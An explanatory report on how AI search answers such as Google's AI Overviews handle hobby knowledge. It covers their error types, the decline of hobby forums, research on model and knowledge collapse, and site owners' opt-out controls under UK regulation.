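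SimpleQA's questions resemble hobby questions that have one answer written down somewhere, such as which river a fish comes from. So 91 percent is a reasonable guess for the accuracy of AI Overviews on hobby facts, though perhaps a little low for common facts and too high for rare ones. It is hardly a guide to their accuracy on diagnostic questions such as "Why do my fish fall ill after every water change?", which has several possible answers, with the right one depending on the tap water, the tank and perhaps the weather.

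### How answers go wrong with good sources at hand

An AI answer can be wrong even when every page behind it is right, for example when it merges two things that share a name. Members of iNaturalist, a site where people record and identify wildlife, discussed one case in *AI (eg. Google) juggle with non-facts*. One member regularly checks sightings of *Hylesia nigricans*, a moth that people often misidentify, partly because Latin Americans use the same common names for the caterpillars of several species. The member reports that Google's AI answer on whether the moth lives in Mexico changed almost daily. Whenever the answer was yes, more mistaken identifications from outside the moth's range seemed to appear on iNaturalist. The member gives no counts, so this is only an impression, but the changing answers show that asking once isn't a reliable test.

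Materials can cause the same confusion. "Silver solder" can mean a soft solder containing a little silver, which melts at around 220 degrees Celsius, or a much stronger alloy for jewellery and metalwork, which melts above 600. If an answer combined the temperature from a page about the soft kind with the strength claims from a page about the hard kind, a clock repairer could make a joint that breaks under load.

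An AI answer that combines two good methods can be worse than one that gives either alone. There are two main ways to start a new aquarium. Some people add bottled ammonia to an empty tank, often to about 2 parts per million, and wait for the bacteria to grow before buying fish. Others put a few fish in at the start and change the water often to keep ammonia as close to zero as possible. Following an answer that settled on 1 part per million with fish in the tank would poison the fish. A model could avoid this mistake by giving only the more popular method, but then a keeper whose circumstances suit the other method would never hear of it.

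AI answers also drop conditions. Morris (2024), in *Google's AI search wants you to glue cheese to your pizza*, reported that soon after AI Overviews launched in 2024, Google's AI claimed that several American presidents had graduated from the University of Wisconsin–Madison. It said Andrew Jackson, who died in 1845, had graduated in 2005. The university's page was about graduates who shared presidents' names, and the overview left out that detail. This was an early version of the feature, and the error was obvious. A similar omission could turn "most beekeepers on Oahu don't treat for mites" into "most beekeepers don't treat for mites", which sounds plausible.

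Another iNaturalist member had asked whether male seahorses are really pregnant. The overview essentially answered yes, without explaining that species differ in where fertilisation happens or that biologists use another word for animals carrying eggs. Most people would be happy with that answer, but an enthusiast would probably want the missing details.

Jokes cause a different kind of error. The advice to put an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue on pizza matched, almost word for word, a joke that a Reddit user had posted 11 years earlier. Google told Morris that such examples came from "very uncommon queries". Specialist hobbyists ask uncommon queries, so this is less reassuring for them than for the average searcher.

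The long-tail problem also applies to jokes. Car enthusiasts tell beginners to top up their blinker fluid, which doesn't exist. A model is unlikely to take this literally, because thousands of pages explain the joke. It is more likely to misread a joke that only a few dozen clock repairers have seen, because no such explanation exists.

Fiction can have the same effect. On the SCP Foundation website, thousands of volunteers write horror stories in the style of classified reports. In 2026, the news site Futurism found at least 20 searches for which Google's AI overviews described SCP inventions as real (Landes, *Google's AI Thinks SCP Horror Monsters Are Real*). One invention was a severed head that scuttles across the ocean floor. In response to another search, about a toaster, the overview answered as if it were the toaster. After the story came out, some of the overviews began to label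 the monsters as fictional.

The SCP site and Wikipedia both state clearly that the stories are fiction. But most of the pages that a search for "SCP-565" finds are written as if it were real. Something similar could happen with a rare plant if the only page about it were a seller's advertisement.

### What hobbyists' own tests can show

In *Anybody incorporating AI into their husbandry?* (mfsb888, 2025), two members of a forum for *Apistogramma*, a group of small South American fish, compared their experiences with chatbots in August 2025. MacZ had asked a chatbot questions whose answers MacZ already knew very well, and found the results disappointing. mfsb888 had a similar experience with ChatGPT on both basic and advanced questions. Both still found chatbots useful for organising things, and mfsb888 dictates tank records to ChatGPT while their hands are wet.

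Asking questions you can already answer is a good way to test AI answers, because you can spot errors that would fool a beginner. But neither member says how many questions they asked or how many answers were wrong, and the models have changed since. Even with those counts, a small test would give only a rough error rate. If a keeper asked ten questions and got three wrong answers, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. With 400 questions and the same share of wrong answers, the range would be about 25 to 35 percent.

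Neither AA-Omniscience nor SimpleQA can stand in for such a test, and some hobbies are further from them than others:

- Mushrooms and plant diseases usually involve a photograph. A score for answering written questions gives no idea of how often a model that knows every fact about the death cap would fail to recognise one.
- Knitting and crochet patterns depend on every row being right. If a model had a 99 percent chance of writing each row correctly, a 60-row pattern would have only about a 55 percent chance of containing no mistakes. The knitter may not notice until the sleeve is finished.
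- Beekeeping and gardening advice depends on place. A test with one correct answer per question would have to decide in advance where the hives are, which removes the hardest part of the problem.
- Reptile and aquarium care often lacks a settled answer to mark against. If a keeper and a vet disagree about a lizard's diet, an AI answer that matches one of them will look wrong to the other.

Researchers could partly account for disagreement among animal keepers by having several experienced ones answer each question separately before anyone sees the AI's answer. They could then mark the AI wrong only when it contradicts something all the keepers agree on. Where the keepers disagree, a good answer should mention the disagreement. Researchers should also count answers that would kill the animal separately from those that are incomplete, because a single error rate would treat both the same.

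### Is a forum reply any better?

Forums can be slow to answer, as the long waits on Ethereum Stack Exchange showed, but people who complain about AI answers often compare them with an ideal forum where an expert replies within the hour. In an emergency, such as fish dying in an aquarium, a chatbot that is right 80 percent of the time may be more useful than an expert who replies too late to save them.

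Forum replies can also be wrong, or unpleasant enough that beginners stop asking. A member of the MonsterFishKeepers thread describes people who insist that anyone keeping discus must change all the water every day, or that a single fahaka puffer needs a 1,000-gallon tank. The member has seen several forums die because a few strong personalities enforced such rules. The member adds that AI at least doesn't call people names, though people with first-hand experience are still much better sources.

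The biggest advantage of a forum is that other members can see a wrong reply and may object, as happened when someone blamed chlorine for the deaths in a 300-gallon tank. If a chatbot gives the same wrong answer to a hundred people, each sees it alone, and perhaps none of them knows enough to object. Links to sources could help, but people rarely click the ones inside AI summaries. Someone on iNaturalist discovered the misidentified moths while checking other people's sightings.

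A forum's correction still has to arrive in time, and on a quiet forum the first wrong reply may be the only one.

Without AI answers, many beginners would read a care sheet, a one-page guide to keeping a species. Care sheets are quick to read and often decent, but websites copy them from each other, which makes them look more reliable than they are. Suppose three keepers each have a 70 percent chance of being right about a lizard's winter temperature. The majority would be right about 78 percent of the time if they reached their views independently, but only 70 percent of the time if two of them copied the third.

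An AI Overview that cites all three sheets would look well supported, and the reader would have no easy way to tell that one person, or a chatbot, wrote them all. Forum members also repeat what they have read, but a reader can at least ask them whether they have kept the animal through a winter.

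## What happens to future AI models if less is written in public?

AI companies build their models partly from text that people post in public. If AI answers lead hobbyists to post less, later models may have less to learn from. The worry rests on four claims:

1. AI models get much of their specialist knowledge from public discussion.
2. AI answers reduce that discussion.
3. Nothing else replaces it.
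4. Later AI answers will therefore be worse than they would have been.

Models clearly learn from public discussion. Chatbots have nearly emptied Stack Overflow, but nobody has shown that they do the same to hobby forums. AI companies also have other ways to train models, so the claim that nothing replaces public discussion is the weakest of the four. Whether answers get worse depends heavily on how fast a hobby changes.

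### What models take from forums

Some AI developers used to publish lists of their training data. According to Han and colleagues, Stack Exchange was a core part of the training data for Meta's LLaMA model and of The Pile, an open collection of training text. Stack Exchange also runs hobby sites, so the data probably included some of their threads along with the programming ones. The biggest companies now keep such lists secret, but OpenAI signed a partnership with Stack Overflow in 2024, so it presumably still wanted the posts.

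Models also learn from books, manuals and journals, which are enough to answer a question about the strength of home-brewed beer. Forums matter most for things that nobody would publish elsewhere, such as which seats from other cars will fit a new car. Kandpal and colleagues' deletion experiment showed that a model can get much worse when its training data lacks the relevant text. Discourse's *The AI Search Revolution's Hidden Dependency* (2026) goes further, claiming that forums are becoming the web's most cited and most trusted source of knowledge, but Discourse sells forum software and so has a commercial interest in that claim.

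### The paradox of reuse

Dario Taraborelli, then at the Wikimedia Foundation, described a "paradox of reuse" in a 2015 talk, *The Sum of All Human Knowledge in the Age of Machines*. As *Good Question!* (2026) summarises it, the more useful a site's content becomes to outside systems, the less reason people have to visit the site and join the community that wrote it. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) argues that chatbots will make this worse because they repeat what they learned in training without naming the source. Even chatbots that list their sources make them less prominent than ordinary search results do.

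The paradox holds only if some of the readers who stay away would have become contributors, and the evidence on this is mixed. *TWikiL* (2022) describes a study by Vincent, Johnson and Hecht, who estimated that Wikipedia's content earned Reddit and Stack Overflow $1.7 million in advertising. They found that posts linking to Wikipedia got a lot of attention on both sites but did not increase Wikipedia's edits or page views. Another team found that links from one large Reddit community raised views of the linked articles.

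King's College London's *Fears of Wikipedia's end overblown but challenges remain, warn researchers* reports a comparison of 12 Wikipedia language editions, six of them in languages where people could use ChatGPT. Page views didn't fall, but they grew more slowly where ChatGPT was available. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025) compared articles that resemble ChatGPT's writing with articles that don't. Among recently created articles, those that resemble it lost more views and edits. The evidence was much stronger for views than for edits, and for older articles the effect on edits was too small to distinguish from chance. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors* quotes the Wikimedia Foundation's warning that fewer visits may mean fewer volunteers.

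People may also stop contributing because they object to AI companies using their work. *Good Question!* cites a study of the photography site Unsplash, where contributors uploaded less and left at higher rates after their pictures went into an AI training set. If forum members react the same way, a forum could get fewer posts even if it keeps its readers.

### How quickly would the record go out of date?

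If everyone stopped posting tomorrow, the old threads would still be there. A small model with made-up numbers shows how much time that buys. Call the useful public record of a hobby K. Each year a share of it, d, goes out of date, and people add an amount N of new useful material:

K next year = K − (d × K) + N

The record stops changing when losses equal additions, which happens when its size, K, equals N/d, where N is the amount added each year and d is the share lost each year. If d is 10 percent and N is 10, K stays at 100. If N then falls to 6, K drops to 96 after one year and about 84 after five, and gradually approaches 60. It takes about six and a half years to fall halfway, to 80.

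The speed depends mostly on d. In the table below, every hobby starts at 100 and loses the same 40 percent of its new material, so each ends up at 60. The yearly shares are guesses.

| Subject | Share out of date each year | K after 1 year | After 5 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joinery with hand tools | 1% | almost 100 | 98 | 93 |
| General aquarium keeping | 10% | 96 | 84 | 65 |
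| New pests, new equipment, newly traded species | 40% | 84 | 63 | 60 |

A model trained in 2040 could learn drawer-making from threads written in 2005, because oak still swells across the grain as it always has. Beekeeping advice on Oahu has gone out of date much faster. Advice written before the varroa mite arrived in 2007 doesn't cover the island's worst problem, and the later advice to treat every colony was wrong for many local bees by 2025.

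The model doesn't distinguish the number of posts from N, the amount of useful material. The thousandth thread about ammonia adds almost nothing to N. If AI answers mainly remove repeated questions, a forum could lose half its posts while N falls by only a few percent.

Rare subjects are more vulnerable. Suppose each thread that people would have written has an independent 40 percent chance of never appearing. If ten people would have described a new pest, the chance of losing all ten descriptions is about one in 10,000, but if only one person would have described it, the chance is 40 percent. An AI system that can search the web may need only one good thread on a subject, so the loss would affect its answers mostly on subjects that only one thread would have covered.

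### Can public knowledge collapse?

In the small model, N falls once and stays at 6. Economists have asked what happens if a shrinking record also discourages people from adding to it.

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, assume that a good decision takes both general and specific knowledge. A fishkeeper, for example, needs to know how bacteria turn ammonia into nitrite, which is general, and what is in the tap water at home, which is specific. Working on a problem produces both kinds. A keeper who tests the water fixes one tank and also adds a little to what everyone knows about tap water. But keepers consider only their own tanks when deciding how hard to work. When an AI supplies the specific answer, they work less and add less to general knowledge.

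The stock, X, changes like this:

1/X next period = 1/(X + new contributions) + change in the world

If X is 1, new contributions are 1 and the world changes by 0.5, then X stays at 1. If contributions fall to 0.4 and stay there, X drops to about 0.82 in the next period and would eventually settle at about 0.72. But general knowledge makes the keeper's own work more worthwhile, so as X falls, people put in less effort, contributions fall again and X falls further.

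Whether this ends in collapse depends on the elasticity of effort, which measures how strongly effort responds to its reward. Acemoglu and colleagues find that knowledge can get stuck at zero only if this elasticity is above 4. At an elasticity of 4, a 10 percent cut in the reward for extra work would make people work about a third less. Above 4, there is a tipping point, and once AI is accurate enough, knowledge collapses whatever its starting level. Below 4, knowledge shrinks but settles at a positive level, although that level approaches zero as the AI's accuracy rises without limit.

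Kallel and El Louadi (2026) point out in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* that Acemoglu and colleagues never measured the elasticity. It probably varies a lot between hobbyists. A bonsai grower enjoys learning about bonsai, so an app that removed the need to learn would remove much of the fun. Krystal, though, wanted her fish to stop dying and might have been happy not to learn the chemistry.

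The model's key assumption is that specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge. That is doubtful for hobbies, since an owner who has never heard of the bacteria can still save a tank by following the advice "change half the water now". The basic version also assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. When Acemoglu and colleagues let it add some, the worst outcome becomes a low level of knowledge instead of none.

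The AI's accuracy about each person's own case is also fixed in these equations, so it doesn't fall when general knowledge disappears. People in the model end up worse off because they can't make sense of good advice. In their own simplified version, Kallel and El Louadi let the advice itself get worse.

Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that every generation in the model consists of identical people who make one choice and disappear. Real communities have elders who pass on what they know. The objection is fair for hobby forums, where somebody who has repaired clocks for forty years may answer questions regardless of what newcomers do.

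In the model, pooling people's knowledge more widely always helps, which is encouraging for forum owners. Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary of the work from MIT, gives well-functioning public forums as an example. But the protection grows slowly. In very large communities, squaring the number of people who share knowledge only doubles the AI accuracy at which collapse sets in.

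### A forum that gets worse as people leave

Taitler and Ben-Porat (2024), in *Braess's Paradox of Generative AI*, study a simpler contest between one AI service and one forum. Braess's paradox is the finding from traffic research that a new road can make everyone's journey longer. Their two key assumptions are that a forum is worth more to each user when more people use it, and that an AI becomes less useful the longer it goes without retraining.

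In one worked example, a freshly trained AI gives each user 3 points, and its value halves in every round without training. The forum gives each user 1 point if everyone uses it, and less as people leave. Everyone starts with the AI, and the company never trains it again. Users get 3 points in the first round and about 1.4 in the second, but less than 0.4 in the fourth, because by then the AI is out of date and the forum has lost most of its members. With only the forum, they would have got 1 point in every round. Their running total is slightly higher with the AI through the sixth round, but lower from the seventh.

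Whether users benefit depends on how often the company trains. In this example, its most profitable schedule is to train in 7 of 20 rounds, and users then do better than they would with the forum alone. Taitler and Ben-Porat prove that in other cases the most profitable schedule leaves users worse off.

However, training always restores the AI to full quality in this model, no matter how few people still post on the forum. The model therefore leaves out the shortage of new material that worries forum owners. It also leaves out web search, which lets real AI systems pick up a new thread without training. The forum's decline is the part of the model that applies best to hobbies. A woodworking forum with 20 members answers fewer questions than one with 2,000, and people who come back to it after a bad AI answer may find nobody there.

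### Training AI on text that AI wrote

Even if the amount of public writing doesn't fall, AI may have produced a growing share of it. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) cites a projection that up to 74 percent of newly indexed web pages may contain text that AI wrote or altered. It also cites an estimate that AI text became about four times as common among top-ranked search results between 2023 and 2025.

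A model that learns mainly from the output of earlier models can drift away from the original human writing. Researchers call this model collapse. *RAG Collapse* (2026) explains it with a die. If a fair die is rolled ten times without landing on 2, and is then re-weighted to match those rolls, it can never land on 2 again. Ten rolls leave out at least one of the six numbers about 73 percent of the time.

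Rare facts are the first to disappear when a model writes new texts based on existing ones. Suppose one aquarium text in a thousand mentions that the eggs of a certain killifish must dry out before they hatch. If a model writes 1,000 texts in the same proportions, there is a 37 percent chance that none mentions this. A fact that appears in 200 of the thousand, such as how much waste goldfish produce, is practically certain to appear again.

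In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, used it to generate an artificial dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. By the fifth generation, the model was given a passage about medieval church towers and produced text about something translated into more than 100 languages. When the researchers mixed a random 10 percent of the original text back in at each generation, performance fell only slightly.

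Their main test kept none of the original text, and real companies don't work like that. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of using AI text. When each generation's output replaced the earlier data, the models got steadily worse. When the researchers added it to the earlier data instead, language models did as well as before or slightly better. In a simplified mathematical version, each new batch adds less error than the last, in the proportions 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. These proportions add up to no more than about 1.64, so the total error stays limited.

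These models were tiny by current standards, and even their "original" training text was children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In a separate test with pictures of faces, the error did rise slowly when the data accumulated. The models still varied the sex of the faces but stopped producing details such as glasses, and a hobby's rare knowledge could be lost in the same way.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) seems to contradict this result, finding that mixing real and AI text still leads to collapse unless the AI share shrinks towards zero. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain much of this kind of disagreement in *Position*, which reviews 28 papers and finds eight definitions of model collapse. Some researchers mean any loss in performance compared with training on human text alone, while others mean errors that grow without limit. A mixture can easily cause the first without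 the second.

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that a catastrophe is unlikely, partly because nobody deletes the existing text on the internet after training a model. Assuming the simplest mathematical version of collapse is correct, they calculate that companies could train trillions of models before noticing its start. But they expect models to lose some rare material, and say that nobody knows how much or how fast. Some of them also worked on the study that found collapse avoidable, so their assessment of the evidence isn't entirely independent.

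Shumailov and colleagues and Gerstgrasser and colleagues both treat the real world as unchanging. They ask whether a model forgets what people once wrote, and keeping the old text largely solves that problem. But old text contains nothing about a parasite that arrives in 2028. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) is closer to the forums' problem because it studies a setting where researchers collect fresh human data at every step. Mixing in that data prevents collapse if it has enough weight in training. So new human writing protects a model against its own errors as well as providing new information.

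### AI-written care guides and pasted replies

Hobbyists have been complaining about AI text for years. In May 2024, Pepere (2024) told the Aquarium Co-Op forum about an online guide to lowering an aquarium's pH with vinegar. The guide's five guidelines were instead the instructions that somebody had given the AI, beginning with advice to avoid certain words "to pass ai detection". Another member had found an article about ropefish with AI pictures that looked like lionfish.

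A member called Chris replied that people had been copying the same useless advice into care guides for years before ChatGPT. That is true, so it is harder to blame AI text for any particular error. But AI makes the copying much easier, and a bad guide without leaked instructions in it would be harder to spot.

Even experienced hobbyists can misjudge who wrote something. In March 2025, brandon429 complained on Reef Central, in *As a hobby, we should disavow ai-written reef articles*, about articles made of bullet points, without chemistry or original photographs, and proposed testing the writer by asking for pictures of their own reef tank. A few posts later, after hearing from someone who had met the suspected writer, brandon429 accepted that the profile was real. The articles could still have been AI-written, but brandon429 had accused the writer of more than the evidence supported.

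Asking for photographs is also a good idea because they can show whose advice works. Pepere once thought a member called Mmiller2001 was "nuts" for contradicting the usual advice about algae. After comparing Mmiller2001's tank with those of the YouTube presenters who gave the usual advice, Pepere changed methods, and Pepere's tanks improved. But Mmiller2001 was close to giving up on offering advice, tired of arguing against care guides and videos. If AI produces more of those guides, forums could lose experts like Mmiller2001 even if they get as many questions as before.

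Members also paste AI text into discussions. In *Stance on AI assistants to write responses to identifications?*, an iNaturalist member describes a recurring pattern. Someone uploads a sighting, and an expert corrects the identification and explains why. The uploader pastes in a long AI reply that defends the wrong species and cites wrong references. The expert answers, the uploader feeds that answer back to the AI, and this continues until the expert gives up. In one case, the expert spent at least 20 to 40 minutes replying to text that took seconds to generate.

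Ten such exchanges could use up all the time of an expert who volunteers five hours a week. The member adds that experts end up working unpaid to improve commercial AI models. Another member doubts that the models would improve, because a thread full of invented references makes poor training data. Some pasted text is fine, though. A third member asked Microsoft's Copilot how to tell two bumblebee species apart and found the answer mostly accurate, but somebody who knows nothing about bees could post it and look like an expert.

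Nobody has counted how common AI-written replies are on hobby forums, and the detector tests on Reddit compared communities without measuring the total. We can't tell from a few complaints whether AI text makes up 1 percent or 30 percent of new hobby posts.

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, analyse an AI that learns from people's beliefs and then influences them. If the AI updates too quickly, no choice of training weights reliably improves what people learn. Specialised systems, each trained on local or topic-specific data, improve learning in every case they consider, while replacing them with one general system makes people worse informed about at least one subject. A specialised beekeeping assistant that learned mainly from Oahu's beekeepers, for example, would be much less likely to tell them to treat every hive.

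### What could replace public threads?

Kallel and El Louadi argue that public posting can fall even if people reason as much as ever, because they may be reasoning in private chats instead. If so, AI companies might learn from those chats. Shumailov and colleagues expect records of genuine human conversations with AI to become more valuable as AI text fills the web. In the small model above, suppose the four missing units of new material all went into chats with one company, which learned from half of them. Its record would then settle at 80, while its rivals and anyone using a search engine would have the public 60.

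This assumes that the company trains on its users' chats and that users report how things turned out. Also, only one person in a chat can look at the fish. If Krystal had told a chatbot that removing the twist tie saved her guppies, it might have agreed, and nobody else could have read the conversation and pointed out that she had also changed 90 percent of the water. People who already know the answer rarely ask a chatbot for it, so chats would contain plenty of beginners' problems and much less of what experts know.

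Companies can also pay for knowledge. Google already licenses Reddit's posts, and a company could hire a clock repairer to write answers to the questions a beginner might ask. But licences don't produce new posts by themselves, and hired experts work best on subjects that someone already knows to ask about, whereas the first sign of a new pest is often a post by a puzzled amateur.

Asking hobbyists directly may also produce deliberately false answers. GaryE, in *AI Harvesting?*, noticed a run of similar questions about aquariums in Facebook groups and wondered whether AI firms were posting them to collect information. One suggested reply was that two stingrays fit in a 10-gallon tank "if you fold them". There was no evidence that AI firms were behind the questions.

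Better models may also need less material. A model trained on information about how related species live could make a sensible guess about a newly imported fish, much as an experienced keeper would. Scores on Artificial Analysis' test of specialist facts have risen quickly, though its questions come from authoritative publications, not forums.

Programming is the best evidence that AI models can keep improving when people post less. Stack Overflow lost almost all its new questions, yet AI kept getting better at programming. But a company can have a model write a program, run it and learn from the result without anyone posting anything, and it can't test advice on keeping lizards that way. A shortage of posts should therefore do the least harm in hobbies that people can simulate or calculate, and the most in those that depend on watching living things.

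The questions that people still ask in public may also be more useful, judging by Stack Overflow's shift towards subjects with little existing material. Han and colleagues found, for example, that the share of tags about OpenAI's programming interface rose almost 19-fold, from 0.008 to 0.150 percent. Some of that growth would have happened anyway, because the product was new. Still, people seem to keep asking in public about things that AI hasn't learned yet, which is where new writing is most valuable.

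Kallel and El Louadi make a similar point about effort. If experts no longer have to explain ammonia, they could spend the time on harder problems and publish more about them. A keeper might write a breeding log, for example. But a keeper who enjoyed helping beginners might instead spend less time on the forum. Researchers could check by following people who answered many basic questions before 2022 and counting the breeding logs, build reports and other long posts they have written since.

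## What can forums, search companies and regulators do?

Since August 31, 2026, website owners worldwide have been able to opt out of Google's AI Overviews without losing their place in the ordinary results, but almost none seem to have done so. A site that opts out loses some visitors, and the overview still appears, using other sources. Publishers who want payment have gone to regulators and courts, but a volunteer forum has much less to bargain with than a newspaper. A forum would probably gain more from keeping the readers who still arrive, though few people have tested ways to do this.

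### Four ways to refuse

Liu lists the controls that websites have had over their use in AI Overviews:

| Control | Available | Keeps a site out of AI Overviews? | Cost in ordinary Google search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking Google's search crawler, or marking pages "noindex" | Always | Yes | Pages disappear, or appear without a description |
| Forbidding text snippets | Always | Yes | Results lose their description, so fewer people click |
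| Blocking Google-Extended | Since September 2023 | No | None |
| The AI setting in Search Console | Worldwide since August 31, 2026; for some UK owners since June 17 | Yes | None, according to Google |

A forum owner can block a crawler by adding a line to robots.txt, a file that lists the pages crawlers should not visit. Blocking Google's search crawler cuts off nearly all the strangers who find a forum through Google, so it suits only a forum whose owner wants it to be private.

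Forbidding snippets, the lines of text under each result, is less drastic, but searchers then see little more than a thread's title, and many titles are as uninformative as "Help please". In a 2019 Google experiment, a similar display cut traffic to news publishers by 45 percent. Liu found that only 0.2 percent of search listings lacked a snippet, so hardly any site owners accepted that loss.

Google-Extended is the Google control that covers only AI training. Before August 31, when sites that blocked it ranked in the top ten results, overviews cited them 40 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for sites that blocked no AI crawlers.

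The newest control for site owners is a setting in Google Search Console. According to Google's help page *Search generative AI control*, switching it on removes a site's links and text from Google's AI search features, usually within a day or two. Google says it doesn't use the choice to rank sites in ordinary search. The setting doesn't cover AI training, so an owner who objects to both uses must also block Google-Extended.

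Owners face a similar choice with ChatGPT. Liu cites Yu-Kai Lin's finding that news sites fell in the traffic rankings after blocking OpenAI's search crawler, but not after blocking its training crawler.

### Did anyone leave?

Only a site's owner can see the new setting, so Liu had to infer its use. A site that opts out should keep its rank in the ordinary results while overviews stop citing it. Liu checked this pattern against one confirmed case, that of Zyppy, a firm that advises websites on search. Zyppy used the setting from September 1 to 29 and published the result. Its appearances in AI features fell by more than 99 percent within an hour and returned when it opted back in. In Liu's data, overviews cited Zyppy on 6 of the 10 pages where it ranked in the top ten shortly before the trial, and on none of the 7 where it did so during the trial.

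Liu then looked at sites that block at least one AI crawler, since they had already refused an AI company access. The data firm Serpstat records the dates of each site's 50 most recent overview citations, and 14,871 of the blocking sites had a full list. If a site had left the overviews on August 31, its list would contain no later citations. A week after the setting opened worldwide, more than 99.5 percent of these sites had a citation from the last two days of the record. The rest may not have left, but only gone uncited in those two days.

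For the following weeks, Liu used archived results pages for about 129,000 searches, each captured twice before August 31 and once after, in some cases as late as November 19. The largest sites that block Google-Extended were those ranking on 20 or more pages in a period. Overviews did not cite 1.3 and 0.4 percent of these sites in the two periods before the change, and 2.4 and 0.4 percent afterwards. The 2.4 percent was only eight sites, and overviews later cited six of them again.

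Liu also ran a difference-in-differences comparison between sites that block Google-Extended and sites on the same results pages that block no AI crawlers. The blockers' citation rate, which started at about 43 percent, rose by 1.1 percentage points relative to the others, although opting out should have lowered it. The blockers were already gaining slightly before August 31. If that trend had continued, the change due to the setting would be 0.3 points, well within the range of chance.

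Reuters may have opted out of AI overviews. Of the 423 blocking sites that Liu followed individually, it was the only one that overviews stopped citing. In November it ranked on 108 results pages, but overviews cited it on none of them. Its ordinary listings kept their snippets, as the new setting would allow, but Reuters hasn't said whether it used the setting.

These results reveal little about small hobby forums. Of every 100 blocking sites that ranked on only one page, about 62 were already left out of overviews. If three of the 100 had opted out, that number would have risen only to about 63, an increase smaller than the usual variation. Liu could therefore have missed dozens of bonsai forums opting out. The first-week test also covers only sites that overviews cite often enough to fill a list of 50.

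Eleven weeks is also a short time. Liu checked 87 much-cited sites that now block Google-Extended and found that at most a third had done so within four months of its launch. More sites may leave later, but most have a good reason to stay.

### Why leaving alone doesn't pay

Suppose that ten forums rank for the same question about repotting a juniper, and that searchers who see an overview make 1,000 clicks a month. The experiment by Agarwal and Sen found that links inside overviews supply about 8 percent of clicks, so say that 80 clicks come through the overview and the ten forums share the other 920 equally. Since overviews cut clicks by about 40 percent, the same searchers would make about 1,670 clicks without one. Forum A's monthly clicks then depend on what the other nine do:

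| | Forum A stays | Forum A leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The other nine stay | 100 | 92 |
| The other nine leave | 172 | 167, because no overview appears |

In both rows, Forum A does better by staying. The same is true of every other forum, so all ten stay and get 100 clicks each, although they would get 167 each if they all left.

Even the figure of 167 is optimistic, because Google can build an overview about junipers from garden centres, care sheets and Reddit. If ten forums left together, they would probably only lose their 8 clicks each. A forum has a stronger position if its material exists nowhere else. For example, if it is the only place that explains how to repair a certain clock, the overview might get noticeably worse without it.

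Some owners may instead want to leave because they fear that a shortened version of their members' advice will kill somebody's fish. But Google would still answer the question, possibly from a worse source. Liu cites research showing that reputable news sites block AI crawlers several times as often as misinformation sites do. If careful forums left while sites full of copied care sheets stayed, beginners would get worse advice.

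### What the British order requires

Google's new setting followed pressure from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). In October 2025, the CMA gave Google's search business a legal status that lets the regulator impose rules on it. On June 3, 2026, it ordered Google to let publishers withhold their text from Google's AI features. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) defines a publisher as anyone who makes content available on the web, so the order covers volunteer-run hobby forums as well as large publishers such as the BBC.

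The CMA's *Publisher CR Notice* bars Google from ranking sites lower in ordinary results for using the controls. Google must also link clearly to its sources and give site owners detailed figures on how people use their content in AI answers. Google has nine months to comply.

By March 2027, owners should be able to withhold single pages. At present the setting covers a whole site or one directory. That works for a shop that keeps its forum in a separate directory, but XenForo normally puts all of a forum's threads in one directory. The owner of a foraging forum therefore can't withhold the threads about identifying mushrooms and leave in the ones about cooking them. Google objected that page-level control would mean constantly revisiting pages, but the CMA replied that it had seen no evidence for this.

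Under the order, Google may still obtain withheld text from open-source datasets, so a copy of an old forum could reach its models that way. The CMA also declined to require separate controls for AI Overviews and AI Mode, partly because more controls would make the choice harder to understand. A forum might reasonably want to appear in AI Overviews but stay out of AI Mode, where people click less.

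Owners also need better figures to decide whether to stay in AI answers. Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026) describes new reports that show how often a site's pages appear in those answers. But owners need to know how many people click, a figure the CMA's draft guidance also listed. Some forums may not even get the new reports. Search Engine Roundtable's *Global* (2026) suggests that owners who can't see them may have sites with too little data.

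The order doesn't require Google to pay anyone. In January, the CMA's *Improving the way Google delivers search services in the UK* (2026) set out a plan to wait 12 months before deciding whether to act on fair terms for publishers. In May, Google announced further AI changes to search, and the CMA has since said it will bring that work forward if needed.

### The lawsuits and the European investigation

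To appear in Google's search results, a site had to let Google use its text in overviews. Publishers complained that this was what economists call a tie, in which a company supplies something essential only if its partners also accept a second deal.

Chegg, which sells homework help, and Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone* and *Variety*, sued Google on this ground in 2025. A US district court dismissed both cases in 2026, and both companies have appealed. According to a Press Gazette report that Liu cites, Penske lost because it had no formal agreement with Google. Forum owners would probably face the same obstacle, since few have signed an agreement with Google about their text.

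Neither Penske nor Chegg seems to have used the new setting for its whole site. When a Penske site appeared in the first ten results, the overview cited it 38 percent of the time before August 31 and 43 percent from October 5 to November 19. For Chegg, the figure rose from 31 to 35 percent.

Liu warns against concluding that the tie never mattered. Before the setting existed, a publisher could not withhold its text without giving up its own search traffic, so Google had no reason to take a threat to do so seriously or to pay. The tie could therefore have cost publishers money even if none of them would have left.

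The European Commission opened an investigation on December 9, 2025, into whether Google used publishers' content in AI overviews without offering them a way to refuse. Publishers can now refuse, so the more important questions may be what Google owes for the earlier period and whether it should pay from now on.

### Who gets paid?

Reddit earns more from its archive than any hobby forum could expect to. Fortune (2024) reported that Reddit signed licensing deals in January 2024 worth $203 million in total over several years. Google reportedly pays Reddit about $60 million a year, and OpenAI signed a similar agreement later in 2024 (Fischer, 2026, *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search*). Reddit's non-advertising revenue, which includes licensing, was $48 million in the third quarter of 2026.

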